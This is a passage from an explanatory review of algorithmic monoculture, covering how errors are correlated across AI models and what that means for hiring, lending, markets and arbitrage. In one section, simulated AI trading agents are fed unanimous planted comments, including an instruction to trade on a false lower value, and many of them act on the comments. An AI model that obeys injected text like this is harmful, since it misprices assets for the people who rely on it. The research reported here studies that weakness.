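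Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues took only the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. HELM's questions have three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time on average. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, chance agreement was 12.7% and actual agreement averaged 42.3%.

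Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer did so on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of all the questions. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore have revealed almost none of those errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

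More accurate models had more similar errors. In the HELM regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. Coming from the same company adds 2 percentage points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rises to about 74%, even if they come from different companies. On HuggingFace, the effect of accuracy was smaller, about 5 points, while sharing a company added 7 and sharing a base architecture added 8.

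More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so shared mistakes can become rarer and harder to catch at the same time. Suppose two early models each get 40 questions out of 100 wrong and give the same wrong answer to 12 of them. Two later models each get 10 wrong and give the same wrong answer to 5. Shared mistakes have fallen from 12 to 5, but r has risen from 30% (12 of 40) to 50% (5 of 10). If 90% of checkers defer to the second model in the earlier recursion, and new bias falls from 12 to 5 units a round, the bias would settle at about 77 instead of 101, a drop of only about a quarter even though shared mistakes fell by more than half.

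Kim and colleagues also used a single model's answers as the answer key for grading the other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake, and it underrated more accurate models. It often inflated the scores of models from its own provider the most.

In the other, simulated firms used the models to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used one model, 75% would get none. With a mix of models, about 20% got none. Mixing models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but left far more than independent rankings would. Some of those excluded may have been unsuited to the job.

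When Kim and colleagues let each firm hire only one person, firms were worst at hiring the best applicants if they all used the same model. They did best when each used the newest model from one of five companies. Those models were more alike than a random mix, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked more when firms shared a model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

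Gorecki and Hardt reach a milder conclusion in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, presented at NeurIPS 2025. They ran 50 language models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. They found real similarity between models, but the models left few people with no recourse. Changing the prompt alone produced some variety, even within one model. The hiring simulation's results may differ partly because it gives interviews to only a quarter of applicants, so many people would be left out even if no model made a mistake.

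### How the baseline changes the answer

To show that two models agree too much, a researcher needs a baseline for how often unrelated models would agree. Suppose an exam asks which planet is the hottest, and the options are Venus, which is correct, Mercury, Mars and Neptune. Of the people who get it wrong, 70% choose Mercury because it is nearest the Sun, and 15% choose each of the others. Two strangers who both get it wrong will then agree 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time. A baseline of one third, which assumes that the wrong options are equally popular, would make it look as if they had copied each other, even though they answered independently.

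Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made this kind of adjustment to the same leaderboard data. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They applied it to every answer option separately to account for some wrong options being more tempting than others. Most of the excess agreement between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs a strong positive correlation became slightly negative. The same happened when they compared their results with a similarity measure by Goel and co-authors, which also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

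This doesn't settle the matter in the optimists' favour, because the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If only three models take the exam and all three choose Mercury, the method will rate the question as very hard, and that difficulty will be enough to explain their agreement. If ten more models then choose Venus, the question will look easier, and difficulty will explain less of the first three models' agreement.

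Jo and colleagues found this effect in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, but correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. The same thing happened with 40 versions of one type of algorithm that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. This kind of test can therefore miss a monoculture. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether HELM's models are independent or so alike that the method cannot detect their correlation.

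They also prove that for any pattern of agreement, some baseline can fully account for it. For example, three models can be right or wrong on a question in eight combinations. A baseline that treats each combination as a separate type of question predicts every result exactly, leaving no excess agreement.

The baseline should depend on what one wants to know. Raw overlap matters most for whether one model can correct another. If two models both choose Mercury, the second fails to catch the first's mistake, whether the cause is shared training data or a tricky question. The adjusted figure is more useful for choosing a remedy, because building models differently will help less if the question misleads almost everyone.

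Neither figure shows whether models are more alike than the people they replace. That takes a human baseline, and Jo and colleagues point out that the researcher must then choose which people to use. Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, made such a comparison on creative tasks and found that answers from different models resembled each other far more than answers from different people did, even after controlling for confounding factors. But creative tasks have no correct answer, so this similarity is not evidence of shared mistakes.

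### Whether open-ended answers are growing more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested whether different providers' models have become more similar over time. They gave open-ended prompts to 69 model versions that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026, and got usable answers from 68. Some prompts asked for original uses of ordinary objects such as a shoe, and others came from real conversations with chatbots. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between answers from different providers' models released around the same time.

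On the object task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the chatbot prompts, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, roughly an eighth as fast per release period. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, varying which models represented each provider, and the trend was downward every time. But each model answered each prompt only once, and the method cannot show why answers converged.

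Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, question what embeddings measure. One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but human annotators rated the pair's overall similarity at 2 out of 5. Across 90 pairs, embeddings matched people's judgments of meaning less closely than a method that compared answers sentence by sentence. They then compared models from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures, including wording, grammar and layout. Answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21.

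These results are compatible with the trend Patel and colleagues reported, because Qiu and colleagues also found that models were converging in overall meaning. Meaning matters more than layout for shared mistakes. Two models that recommend the same wrong drug make the same mistake even if only one uses bullet points.

Similar models could still act differently from one another when rewarded for it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. One version rewarded players for giving the same answer as another player of the same kind, and another version rewarded them for giving a different one. When matching was rewarded, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, the copies still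 matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

Many models wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but two copies of the same model still often gave the same answer. Copies matched less often when the researchers told them to list many valid answers and pick one at random. Pairs of different models also matched less often than copies did, but still more often than people. A firm that wants a different answer would therefore benefit from using another provider's model, though less than from asking another person.

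### What pushes providers together and apart

In heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*, Emily Wenger attributes the similarity between models to their training data, which is roughly the same for all developers: the whole internet. Providers also compete on the same public benchmarks, so they benefit from getting the same questions right. Some train a model on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation, which can pass on mistakes along with skills. Patel and colleagues could not rule out distillation as a hidden link between providers in their analysis.

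Human raters may also make models more similar. Providers pay people to judge answers and then train models to produce answers that raters prefer, so raters with similar tastes or instructions would push different models the same way. Qiu and colleagues followed two sets of models through the stages of training and found that the later stages, which include learning from preferences, generally made answers more similar in meaning. They don't establish that raters were the cause.

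Each company's fine-tuning makes its models differ from those of other companies. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) found that how a model held its position under pressure depended on which laboratory had built it. But when asked to pick a word, 27 of the 44 models chose "serendipity" at least once in four tries. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covers 105 models, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses in 28 of 96 categories.

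Models from competing providers seem to differ most in visible style. Qiu and colleagues scored similarity on a scale where 1 means that two models' answers are as alike as two answers from one model, and 0 means that they are as different as answers to randomly chosen prompts. Sentence-level content scored 0.81, the use of headings 0.24, and opening and closing phrases 0.12 and 0.10. The wording of explanations may also differ little by company. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models explained their answers to statistics questions, and the average similarity in wording was 0.509 for models from the same company and 0.481 for models from different companies.

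### Whether customers switch over a flaw they cannot see

A customer can notice an irritating opening phrase in a model's replies on the first day and change providers. A biased credit model is harder to notice, and the lender paying for it is not the person it harms.

Suppose a lender tests two models on 10,000 applicants, 300 of them freelancers. Model A wrongly rejects 60 freelancers and 400 other people. Model B wrongly rejects 20 freelancers and 500 others. If the lender could count these mistakes, it would find 460 for A and 520 for B, and would reasonably buy A. Competition would then have rewarded the model with fewer mistakes overall, even though it wrongly rejects three times as many freelancers as B. In practice the lender couldn't make this count, because it never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

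Competition is therefore most likely to correct a bias that makes a model noticeably worse, on average, for the customers who pay for it. Even then, a provider can tell from losing customers that something is wrong, but not what it is.

Customers may also have fewer alternatives than there are brands. *When Machines Disagree* (Cheng, Hu and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT had 59.7% of American chatbot users and Microsoft Copilot 14.4%. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT models, so about 74% of the market relied on one family of models. Someone who left ChatGPT for Copilot because of a biased answer would probably have found the same bias there.

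### Whether the differences reach markets

A mix of providers protects a market only if their differences show up in what people or programs do. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) tested this in simulated stock markets with 15 trading agents, five each on the small open models Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They kept the mix of agents fixed and changed the wording of company news.

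When a layoff announcement included explanations, the agents running on Mistral traded at 75% of their opportunities instead of 14%. Their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, though they were still a third of the agents. The market switched from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders. A second announcement, about raising money, changed which models traded but barely changed the total, from 26 net sell orders to 29, because the models' reactions offset one another.

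In a preregistered follow-up, Li and Bandyopadhyay added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to identical facts about six new events. This moved an average of 21% of trading decisions from one model family to another, and 14% in a repeat with new wording. In three of the six events, the wording changed which family gained. So a market that uses models from three providers can still get most of its orders from one, and a company can influence which one by how it words its news. The experiments used small models and don't show whether prices became less accurate.

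In a study using real share prices, Cheng and colleagues asked models from six providers how headlines about American companies in 2023 and 2024 would affect each company's shares. The models often disagreed. Given the news that the cinema chain AMC had sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four predicted that it would help the share price the next day, while OpenAI's and Google's predicted that it would hurt it. The models' explanations suggested that the disagreement came from different reasoning about cause and effect, not only from chance.

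When the providers' disagreement about a stock was one standard deviation higher, its returns were 0.12% lower over the following week, excluding the first day. This link was 67% weaker during unexpected ChatGPT outages, which suggests that investors were acting on chatbots' answers.

Cheng and colleagues explain the lower returns with a theory by the economist Edward Miller. If betting on a falling price is difficult, pessimists mostly stay out of the market, and the optimists' purchases push the price too high. The price then drifts down as the optimism fades. On this account, disagreement among providers did not prevent mispricing, because the users whose models gave a useful warning lacked the means to act on it.

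### What evidence would move each side

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice questions and from models that providers have since replaced. The most useful next test would give the same cases to current models from several providers and to the professionals whose work the models take over. The outcome of each case would need to be known, as it is for loans that a lender granted regardless of score. Researchers would estimate how hard each case is from the professionals' answers as well as the models'.

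Optimists would have reason to change their minds if models from different providers repeated one another's mistakes far more often than loan officers repeat one another's. If both groups did so about equally often, pessimists would have to accept that replacing loan officers with several providers' models makes mistakes only slightly less independent.

The argument about competition needs a different test. A researcher could publish an audit showing that one provider's model is biased against a small group and its rivals' models aren't, and then track whether the provider's customers leave. If lenders left even though the bias cost them nothing, and the provider fixed its model in response, competition would be correcting biases that the earlier example suggests it will miss. If they stayed, a rival's better model would help only freelancers who applied to a lender that used it.

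## Trading against a mistake that many traders share

Trading against a shared mistake might remove it even where competition between providers does not. Strict arbitrage means buying something in one market and simultaneously selling the same thing for more in another. Economists also use the word for the riskier practice of buying an asset below its fair value and holding it until the price recovers, which is the kind that could correct a shared bias.

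The optimists' argument that markets correct shared mistakes depends on a trader having an independent signal and enough capital to hold a position until prices correct. Long before anyone traded with AI, economists explained why that capital can run out.

### How a trader can be right and still lose

Suppose a fund with 10 million of capital borrows another 10 million and buys 20 million worth of an asset at 90 per unit. The asset is worth 100 but trades lower because most traders' models undervalue it. If the price recovers to 100, the fund makes about 2.2 million. If the models' error grows first and the price falls to 80, the fund loses about 2.2 million, or 22% of its capital, even though its estimate of the asset's value is correct. The potential profit per unit has then doubled from 10 to 20, so this would be the best time to buy more.

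But the fund may have to sell. It now has 7.8 million of capital and holds 17.8 million of the asset. If its lender limits its holding to twice its capital, it must sell 2.2 million. If its investors also withdraw a quarter of the remaining capital, it must sell 6.1 million in all, about a third of its holding, at the lowest price so far. Those sales push the price down further. If the price then returns to 100, the fund makes 0.7 million instead of the 2.2 million it would have made without selling.

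In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) explained why investors withdraw at such a bad moment. Most arbitrageurs trade with money from people who can't easily check a manager's reasoning and so judge her by her results. A 22% loss looks the same to them whether she misjudged the asset or other traders' mistake got worse. Arbitrage can therefore be weakest when prices are furthest from fair value. A manager who expects withdrawals will start with a smaller position. Without borrowing, the fund would have lost only 11% at a price of 80, but it would also have bought half as much and done less to correct the price.

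AI advice on how much to buy could make this problem worse. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes a test in which the investment firm Elm Partners let four AI models read advance copies of *Wall Street Journal* front pages and bet on American shares and government bonds. Claude and ChatGPT predicted price direction about as accurately as elite traders, but all four models took too much risk, with volatility of 20–40% against a recommended range of roughly 7–15%. An arbitrageur who let such a model choose the size of her positions could be right about a price and still run out of money before the price recovered.

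### Why well-informed traders hold back

A trader who uses only her own money also takes a risk if she might need to sell before the price recovers. Suppose an asset worth 100 trades at 90, and next year its price is equally likely to be 100 or 84. A buyer gains 2 on average but has an even chance of losing 6. A cautious trader will buy only a little, so the price stays near 90. The asset is worth 100 throughout, so the only risk is that other traders' mistake will grow.

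De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1990) called this noise-trader risk, after traders whose beliefs have nothing to do with an asset's value. Despite the name, the risk depends on errors in the same direction, which this reference calls bias. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) explains that arbitrageurs could eliminate the mispricing if noise traders' misperceptions were uncorrelated. A widely shared model could therefore create this risk by giving many traders the same misperception.

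De Long and co-authors also cast doubt on Friedman's claim that people who trade on mistakes lose money and leave the market. In their model, traders who are somewhat too optimistic hold more of the risky asset than others. Their own changing moods create the risk, and they earn the higher return that comes with it. Over some range of optimism, they earn more on average than traders who judge the asset correctly.

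Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, studied traders who know that an asset is overpriced but don't know how many others have noticed. No single trader can bring the price down. Suppose an asset worth 100 trades at 130 and rises by 2% a month. A fund that bets against it alone loses about 10% in five months, while a fund that keeps holding it gains about 10%. Each fund wants to sell just before the others do, so for a while even well-informed traders help keep the bubble going. It bursts once enough of them have sold.

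An accurate shared model could help here, because arbitrageurs who consulted it would all learn of the bubble at about the same time and could sell together instead of waiting for one another. But if the model made the same mistake as the buyers, nobody who relied on it would know there was a bubble.

### When the arbitrageur consults the same model

The theories above all assume that someone knows the fair value. Suppose instead that an asset is worth 100 and most traders' models value it at 80. An arbitrageur estimates 100 from her own research, but she gives equal weight to the model's estimate and settles on 90. She will stop buying when the price reaches 90, however much capital she has. If she trusts the model completely, she sees no mispricing at 80 and doesn't trade. Her investors could make the problem worse, because after a 22% loss they might ask a chatbot whether she has overvalued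 the asset, and a chatbot with the same bias would tell them that she has.

Ross and colleagues tested how alike AI traders are by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between price and fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that the gap explained, then compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models were, the more their remaining behaviour matched. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. Even with an unlimited number of such models, the mix would still have about half the variance of a single model.

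However, the remaining behaviour may include good judgment. All the models saw the same analysts' opinions, so two capable models that responded sensibly to them would count as correlated. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so they are not 21 independent pieces of evidence.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset whose fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were AI agents that received an imperfect estimate of the fair value, and the rest traded at random. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to fair value as the AI agents' share of the market grew. When every trader was an AI agent, the average gap was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet has the highest scores of the three on general tests of ability, but it left the largest gap because it placed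 smaller orders for a given mispricing.

Similar models can therefore correct a price quickly if they have the right information. But the experiment gave that information to the AI agents and withheld it from the random traders, so it didn't test whether the models could have found it themselves.

In another test, every AI agent read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When the fair value rose to 120, an agent that believed the comments would have estimated the true value at roughly 92 to 96 and sold at 100 when it should have bought. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between price and fair value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's. When the comments were generic and mixed,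 every order from all three models did.

This is an extreme case. The comments were unanimous and included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the agents may partly have been following that instruction. Nobody in the market had an independent source to check the comments against. Real news is seldom so uniform, and in Li and Bandyopadhyay's markets the wording of an announcement often affected one model family more than another.

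Ross and colleagues' mathematics suggests that mixing providers would help with only part of this problem. They split the behaviour that the price gap doesn't explain into a part common to one model family, a part common to all traders because they are in the same situation, and a part unique to each agent. If these parts make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the variance, that behaviour has a correlation of 0.5 between two agents from the same family and 0.3 between two from different families. Using different models removes the correlation that comes from sharing a family, but not an error that every agent picks up from the same false report.

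Traders can also move together by herding, which means ignoring their own information and following others. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested four language models on an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with finance professionals. Each trader saw what earlier traders had done and received a private signal about an asset. The signal was right 70% of the time. In the version where following others could be profitable, the models acted on their own signals in 97% of decisions on average, compared with 51% for the professionals. The professionals herded in about 6% of decisions, and the models never did.

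That independence was partly a mistake. In one round, an asset that would end up worth either 0 or 100 was trading at 62 after four purchases and one sale. If each trade reflected a signal that was right 70% of the time, each purchase multiplied the odds of the higher value by 7/3, and each sale divided them by 7/3. A trader with a bad signal of her own should have put the odds at (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which implies a value of about 84. Hansen and Lee calculate 83, after allowing for traders without information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its own signal, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. Selling would have lowered a price that was already too low.

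The models herded when Hansen and Lee prompted them to make profit-maximising decisions. When red stood for good news and green for bad, they acted correctly on their signals in 51% of decisions instead of 99%, and traded the wrong way on both signals in 25%. Everyone who uses these models could easily share a mistake like that. The low rate of herding is also less reassuring because the experiment gave each agent a separate signal, whereas investors who ask the same chatbot about the same company may all get the same one.

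In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found bubbles even though the fair value was easy to work out. Up to 24 AI agents traded a single stock for 20 rounds. Each share paid 0.7 per round on average, cash earned 5%, and the experimenters bought back every share for a fixed sum at the end. The fair value was therefore 14, the amount of cash that would also earn 0.7 per round. Yet the agents tended to expect recent price rises to continue, and during bubbles their written plans described chasing momentum and riding the bubble. Informed traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model behave in much the same way.

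Prompts that discouraged these habits made the bubbles significantly smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made the bubbles larger. So the company that writes the standard prompt for a popular trading tool could weaken or strengthen a shared bias for all its users. However, Ouyang and Sui's agents could not borrow money or sell shares they didn't own, which limited how far sceptical agents could push the price down.

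### What changed when ChatGPT went offline

In real markets nobody knows the fair value for certain, but researchers can compare trading with and without a popular AI model. One study used 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours and lasted from 16 to 390 minutes. For 2,340 stocks that small investors trade heavily, it compared five-minute intervals during each outage with the same times of day on the five previous trading days. OpenAI gave causes for 11 of the outages, all technical faults with no plausible link to the stock market.

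| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Number of small investors' trades | −6.3% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −15% |
| Effective spread (a cost of trading) | −4.4% |
| Price volatility within the day | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

He concludes that ChatGPT makes small investors' opinions more alike. Shared mistakes can move an industry or the whole market, which would explain why the last two rows show the largest falls. Stocks also moved together less during outages, when the strongest common pattern within an industry explained 14.1% of the variation in returns, compared with 20.8% at normal times.

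Trading in the same direction is harmful only if the direction is wrong, so He examined what prices did afterwards. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by small investors preceded further falls over the next 15 minutes and then a rebound over three to five days, which suggests that they had overreacted. During outages, the rebound disappeared. Small investors also traded more against recent price movements during outages, for instance by buying shares that had fallen overnight. Such trading can be a small corrective force, and ChatGPT seems to weaken it.

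Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, also studied ChatGPT outages and came to a more favourable conclusion. They too found that trading volume, price impact and the variability of returns fell during the outages. But they take the smaller price impact as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading. Dealers raise their prices after a purchase if they think the buyer may know something, and they have less reason to do so when such buyers are absent. Volume fell more for companies with fresh news and for those held by short-term institutional investors. They also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative over the long run.

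The two studies largely agree on what happened during outages but disagree about why, and both explanations could be right. Suppose bad news should cut a share price from 100 to 90. Without ChatGPT, the price might fall only to 96 in the first week because investors read the news slowly. With ChatGPT, small investors might push the price down to 87 before it recovers to 90. They would have overreacted, as He found, but the price would still end up more accurate, as Cheng, Lin and Zhao found.

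The evidence for overreaction is weaker than the evidence that trading changed. In He's study, the estimates of how outages alter the rebound are significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the pattern appears for selling but not for buying. If ChatGPT were pushing small investors to the same side, their orders should have become less one-sided during outages, but the study found no significant change. It infers disagreement between investors from unusual trading volume, since the data don't include their opinions or show who used ChatGPT. The study also cites contrary evidence from Italy, where Even-Tov and co-authors found that a temporary ban on ChatGPT made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile.

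Some investors probably switched to another chatbot during outages, which would make ChatGPT's influence look smaller than it is. *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* (Lu, Xu and Vulicevic, 2026), as described in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026), addresses this by separating outages that hit one provider from those that hit several at once. It covers outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. If single outages barely mattered and joint ones did, that would suggest investors treat the chatbots as interchangeable. The study also focuses on outages that coincided with company news and lasted beyond the market's close, and it measures returns over whole days.

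None of these designs can easily detect a bias that lasts for months. An outage of an hour or two shows how people trade when they are briefly without their usual tool. If a model had undervalued a company for a year, its users would already have sold their shares, and an outage would not make them buy them back.

### Whether investors' holdings are growing more alike

Over longer periods, researchers can look at how quickly profitable patterns disappear and at what funds hold. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, estimate how long a trading signal, meaning a pattern that predicts returns, stays profitable once many funds use AI. Their formula for the time in which a signal loses half its value is

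half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ),

where θ is the rate at which signals fade anyway and δ is the extra rate caused by AI traders who act on the same signals. With θ at 0.012 a month and no AI, the half-life is about 58 months. Adding a δ of about 0.027 cuts it to 18 months, which is their estimate for today.

The 18-month figure is less of a prediction than it seems. Meng and Chen take it from how fast recent signals have faded, then choose the δ that makes their formula match it. The formula would give the same figure if signals were fading faster for another reason, such as cheaper trading.

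If they are right, shorter half-lives mean that mispricings AI models can detect now disappear sooner, because a signal stops being profitable once enough traders have acted on it. But traders who rely on the models won't see an opportunity in a mistake the models themselves make, and faster trading on what the models can detect does nothing to remove it. Finding such a mistake takes independent research, which someone has to fund.

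The 42% rise in portfolio similarity in the Meng and Chen paper covered by The Straits Times comes from a simulation built to resemble fund holdings data, though the newspaper presents the work as evidence from the holdings themselves. Their other paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), uses the quarterly reports that large American investment managers file, and finds a rise of about 12%. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the "post-AI" period. The share of their ten largest holdings that managers had in common rose from 38% to 52%.

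That "post-AI" period runs from the last quarter of 2016 to the end of 2022, starting six years before ChatGPT's release and ending about a month after it. At most, the rise could reflect earlier kinds of machine learning. Portfolios can also grow more alike without any trading. If two funds each have 5% of their money in the same technology company and its shares triple while their other holdings keep the same value, both will have nearly 14% in it. Meng and Chen check their results against passive investing and the largest companies, and they call their evidence on causes suggestive, not definitive.

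ThinkAdvisor reports more direct evidence of what chatbots recommend, from a working paper by researchers at Rice, Michigan State and Berkeley. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to manage imaginary household investments. All four recommended a small number of assets, mostly large technology companies. One version of ChatGPT chose about 20 assets and kept 18–20% of the money in Nvidia. The chosen companies had nearly ten times as much news coverage as the average company, and the researchers found that media attention was a major reason for the choices.

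This preference could reinforce itself if recommendations raised a company's share price and the rise attracted more coverage. An arbitrageur could bet against the company, but she would risk losing money if the cycle continued. The sums may be too small to affect the share prices of the largest companies. If a million people each invested 10,000 dollars and put a fifth of it into Nvidia, they would buy 2 billion dollars' worth, which is less than 0.1% of a company worth several trillion. The preference could still harm those investors by leaving them with too much in a few stocks, and trading against them wouldn't fix that.

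None of this research proves that AI makes markets more fragile, as the Straits Times points out, and investors crowded into technology shares long before AI existed.

### Decisions that no market prices

Arbitrage needs something to buy or sell. Lending partly meets this condition because lenders often sell bundles of loans to investors. Suppose a shared model scores freelancers' risk of default at 9% when it is actually 5%. If lenders want to earn 5% after defaults and recover nothing from borrowers who default, they will charge 15.4%, since 0.91 × 1.154 = 1.05. An investor who knows the true risk can buy the loans and earn 9.6%. If enough investors competed for the loans, the interest rate could fall to about 10.5%, and freelancers would pay less even if no lender replaced its model. But if the model rejects freelancers outright, investors can't correct its error because there are no loans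 to buy.

A trader who discovers that a hiring model overlooks good people can't buy shares in those people. She could bet against a company that uses the model, but its share price depends far more on sales and interest rates than on a few missed hires. If the company's rivals use the same model, she can't invest in a competitor that hires better. And even if her bet paid off, the company wouldn't learn from it that its hiring was at fault.

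Where there is no market, an opponent may supply some of the corrective pressure. Ross and colleagues sketch how this might work in medical billing, where hospitals could use AI to claim as much as possible and insurers could use it to pay as little as possible. An insurer profits from finding an overcharge, much as an arbitrageur profits from a wrong price, but it also profits from refusing a valid claim. If hospitals' models share one bias and insurers' models share another, patients could face both inflated bills and wrongful refusals. Ross and colleagues have not tested this.

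Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can put a price on some questions that no other market covers. The bets need an outcome that everyone can check, such as who wins an election. A bet on whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job could never be settled, because she never did the job.

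## Who still pays for an independent opinion?

Forming an independent opinion takes time and money. An arbitrageur has to work out the fair value before correcting a shared mistake, a lender has to study freelancers' accounts, and a doctor has to examine the patient before reading a model's diagnosis. As shared models become cheaper and more accurate, fewer people may think their own research is worth doing.

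### Why some error has to remain

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Grossman and Stiglitz explained why a price can't reflect everything that people could find out. Traders in their model can pay to learn part of what a share will return, or watch the price for free. Those who pay buy when the share is too cheap and sell when it is too expensive. Their trades move the price, so the other traders can work out some of the paid information from it.

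If the price reflected all the information traders could buy, those who paid for it would do no better than those who didn't, and they would all stop paying. But once nobody pays, the price contains no information, and anyone who buys some can profit from it. So the market settles only if something hides part of the information, such as random changes in the number of shares for sale. Traders who pay then earn just enough extra to cover the fee.

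In Grossman and Stiglitz's worked example, the price reveals this share of the information (the squared correlation between the two):

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here c is the fee, a is how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the quality of the information. When n is 1, the information explains half of the variation in the share's return. In that case, the price reveals 89% of the information if a × c is 0.05, and 51% if the fee is four times as high. Random changes in supply don't appear in the formula because when they hide more of the information, buying it becomes more profitable, and just enough extra traders buy it to make the price as accurate as before.

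A free AI estimate resembles the price in this model because it gives everyone much of what others have learned. When the estimate is accurate, researchers can profit little from finding its errors, so the last errors remain as long as they are worth less than the cost of finding them. If the errors grow, research becomes more profitable and more people do it. The amount of error that remains depends mainly on the cost of independent research.

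### Who collects the gain

In a hypothetical market, twenty lenders share a model that misjudges some freelancers. Studying freelancers' accounts would cost a lender 30,000 a year. Lending to the misjudged freelancers would bring in 100,000 a year, split equally among the lenders that can identify them. A lender that does this alone gains 70,000 after costs. If three do it, each gains about 3,300, and if a fourth joins, each of the four loses 5,000. So three lenders will pay for the study and the other seventeen will rely on the model. This is the hopeful side of the argument, because independent judgment is worth most when few others exercise it.

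But the lender has to be able to keep what it earns. If rivals can see whom it approves and offer those freelancers a slightly lower rate, the 100,000 might shrink to 20,000. Then no lender will pay for the study, and the model's error will remain.

Many people who could correct a model earn nothing extra for doing so. A salaried doctor who spends an extra half hour and finds that the model is wrong earns the same as before, while the patient benefits. An official who overturns a model's refusal of a benefit helps the claimant but uses up part of the agency's budget. In these jobs, larger errors don't raise the reward for checking, so the errors could grow without attracting anyone to look for them.

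### Following an answer one doubts

People may also follow the common answer when their own evidence is against it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes informational cascades, in which people see what others chose before them and rationally do the same, whatever their own evidence suggests. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) reaches a similar result and shows that the outcome is inefficient for the group.

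Suppose doctors choose one after another between two treatments. Each has private evidence that points to the better treatment 70% of the time, and can see what earlier doctors chose but not why. If the first two choose treatment A, the third chooses A even if her own evidence favours B, because she has two signals against one. The fourth doctor therefore learns nothing from her choice, and he also chooses A whatever his own evidence favours. The first two doctors are both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their evidence balances and the process starts again. There is a 16% chance that everyone eventually settles on the worse treatment, even though pooling the evidence of many doctors would almost always reveal the better one.

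An AI model that everyone consults can have this effect from the first doctor onwards. If the model is right 85% of the time and a doctor's own evidence is right 70% of the time, the model is right in 71% of the cases where they disagree, so she should follow it. But if 21 doctors all follow the model, they are all wrong together 15% of the time, and their choices don't show that anyone's evidence disagreed. If they voted on their own evidence instead, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time.

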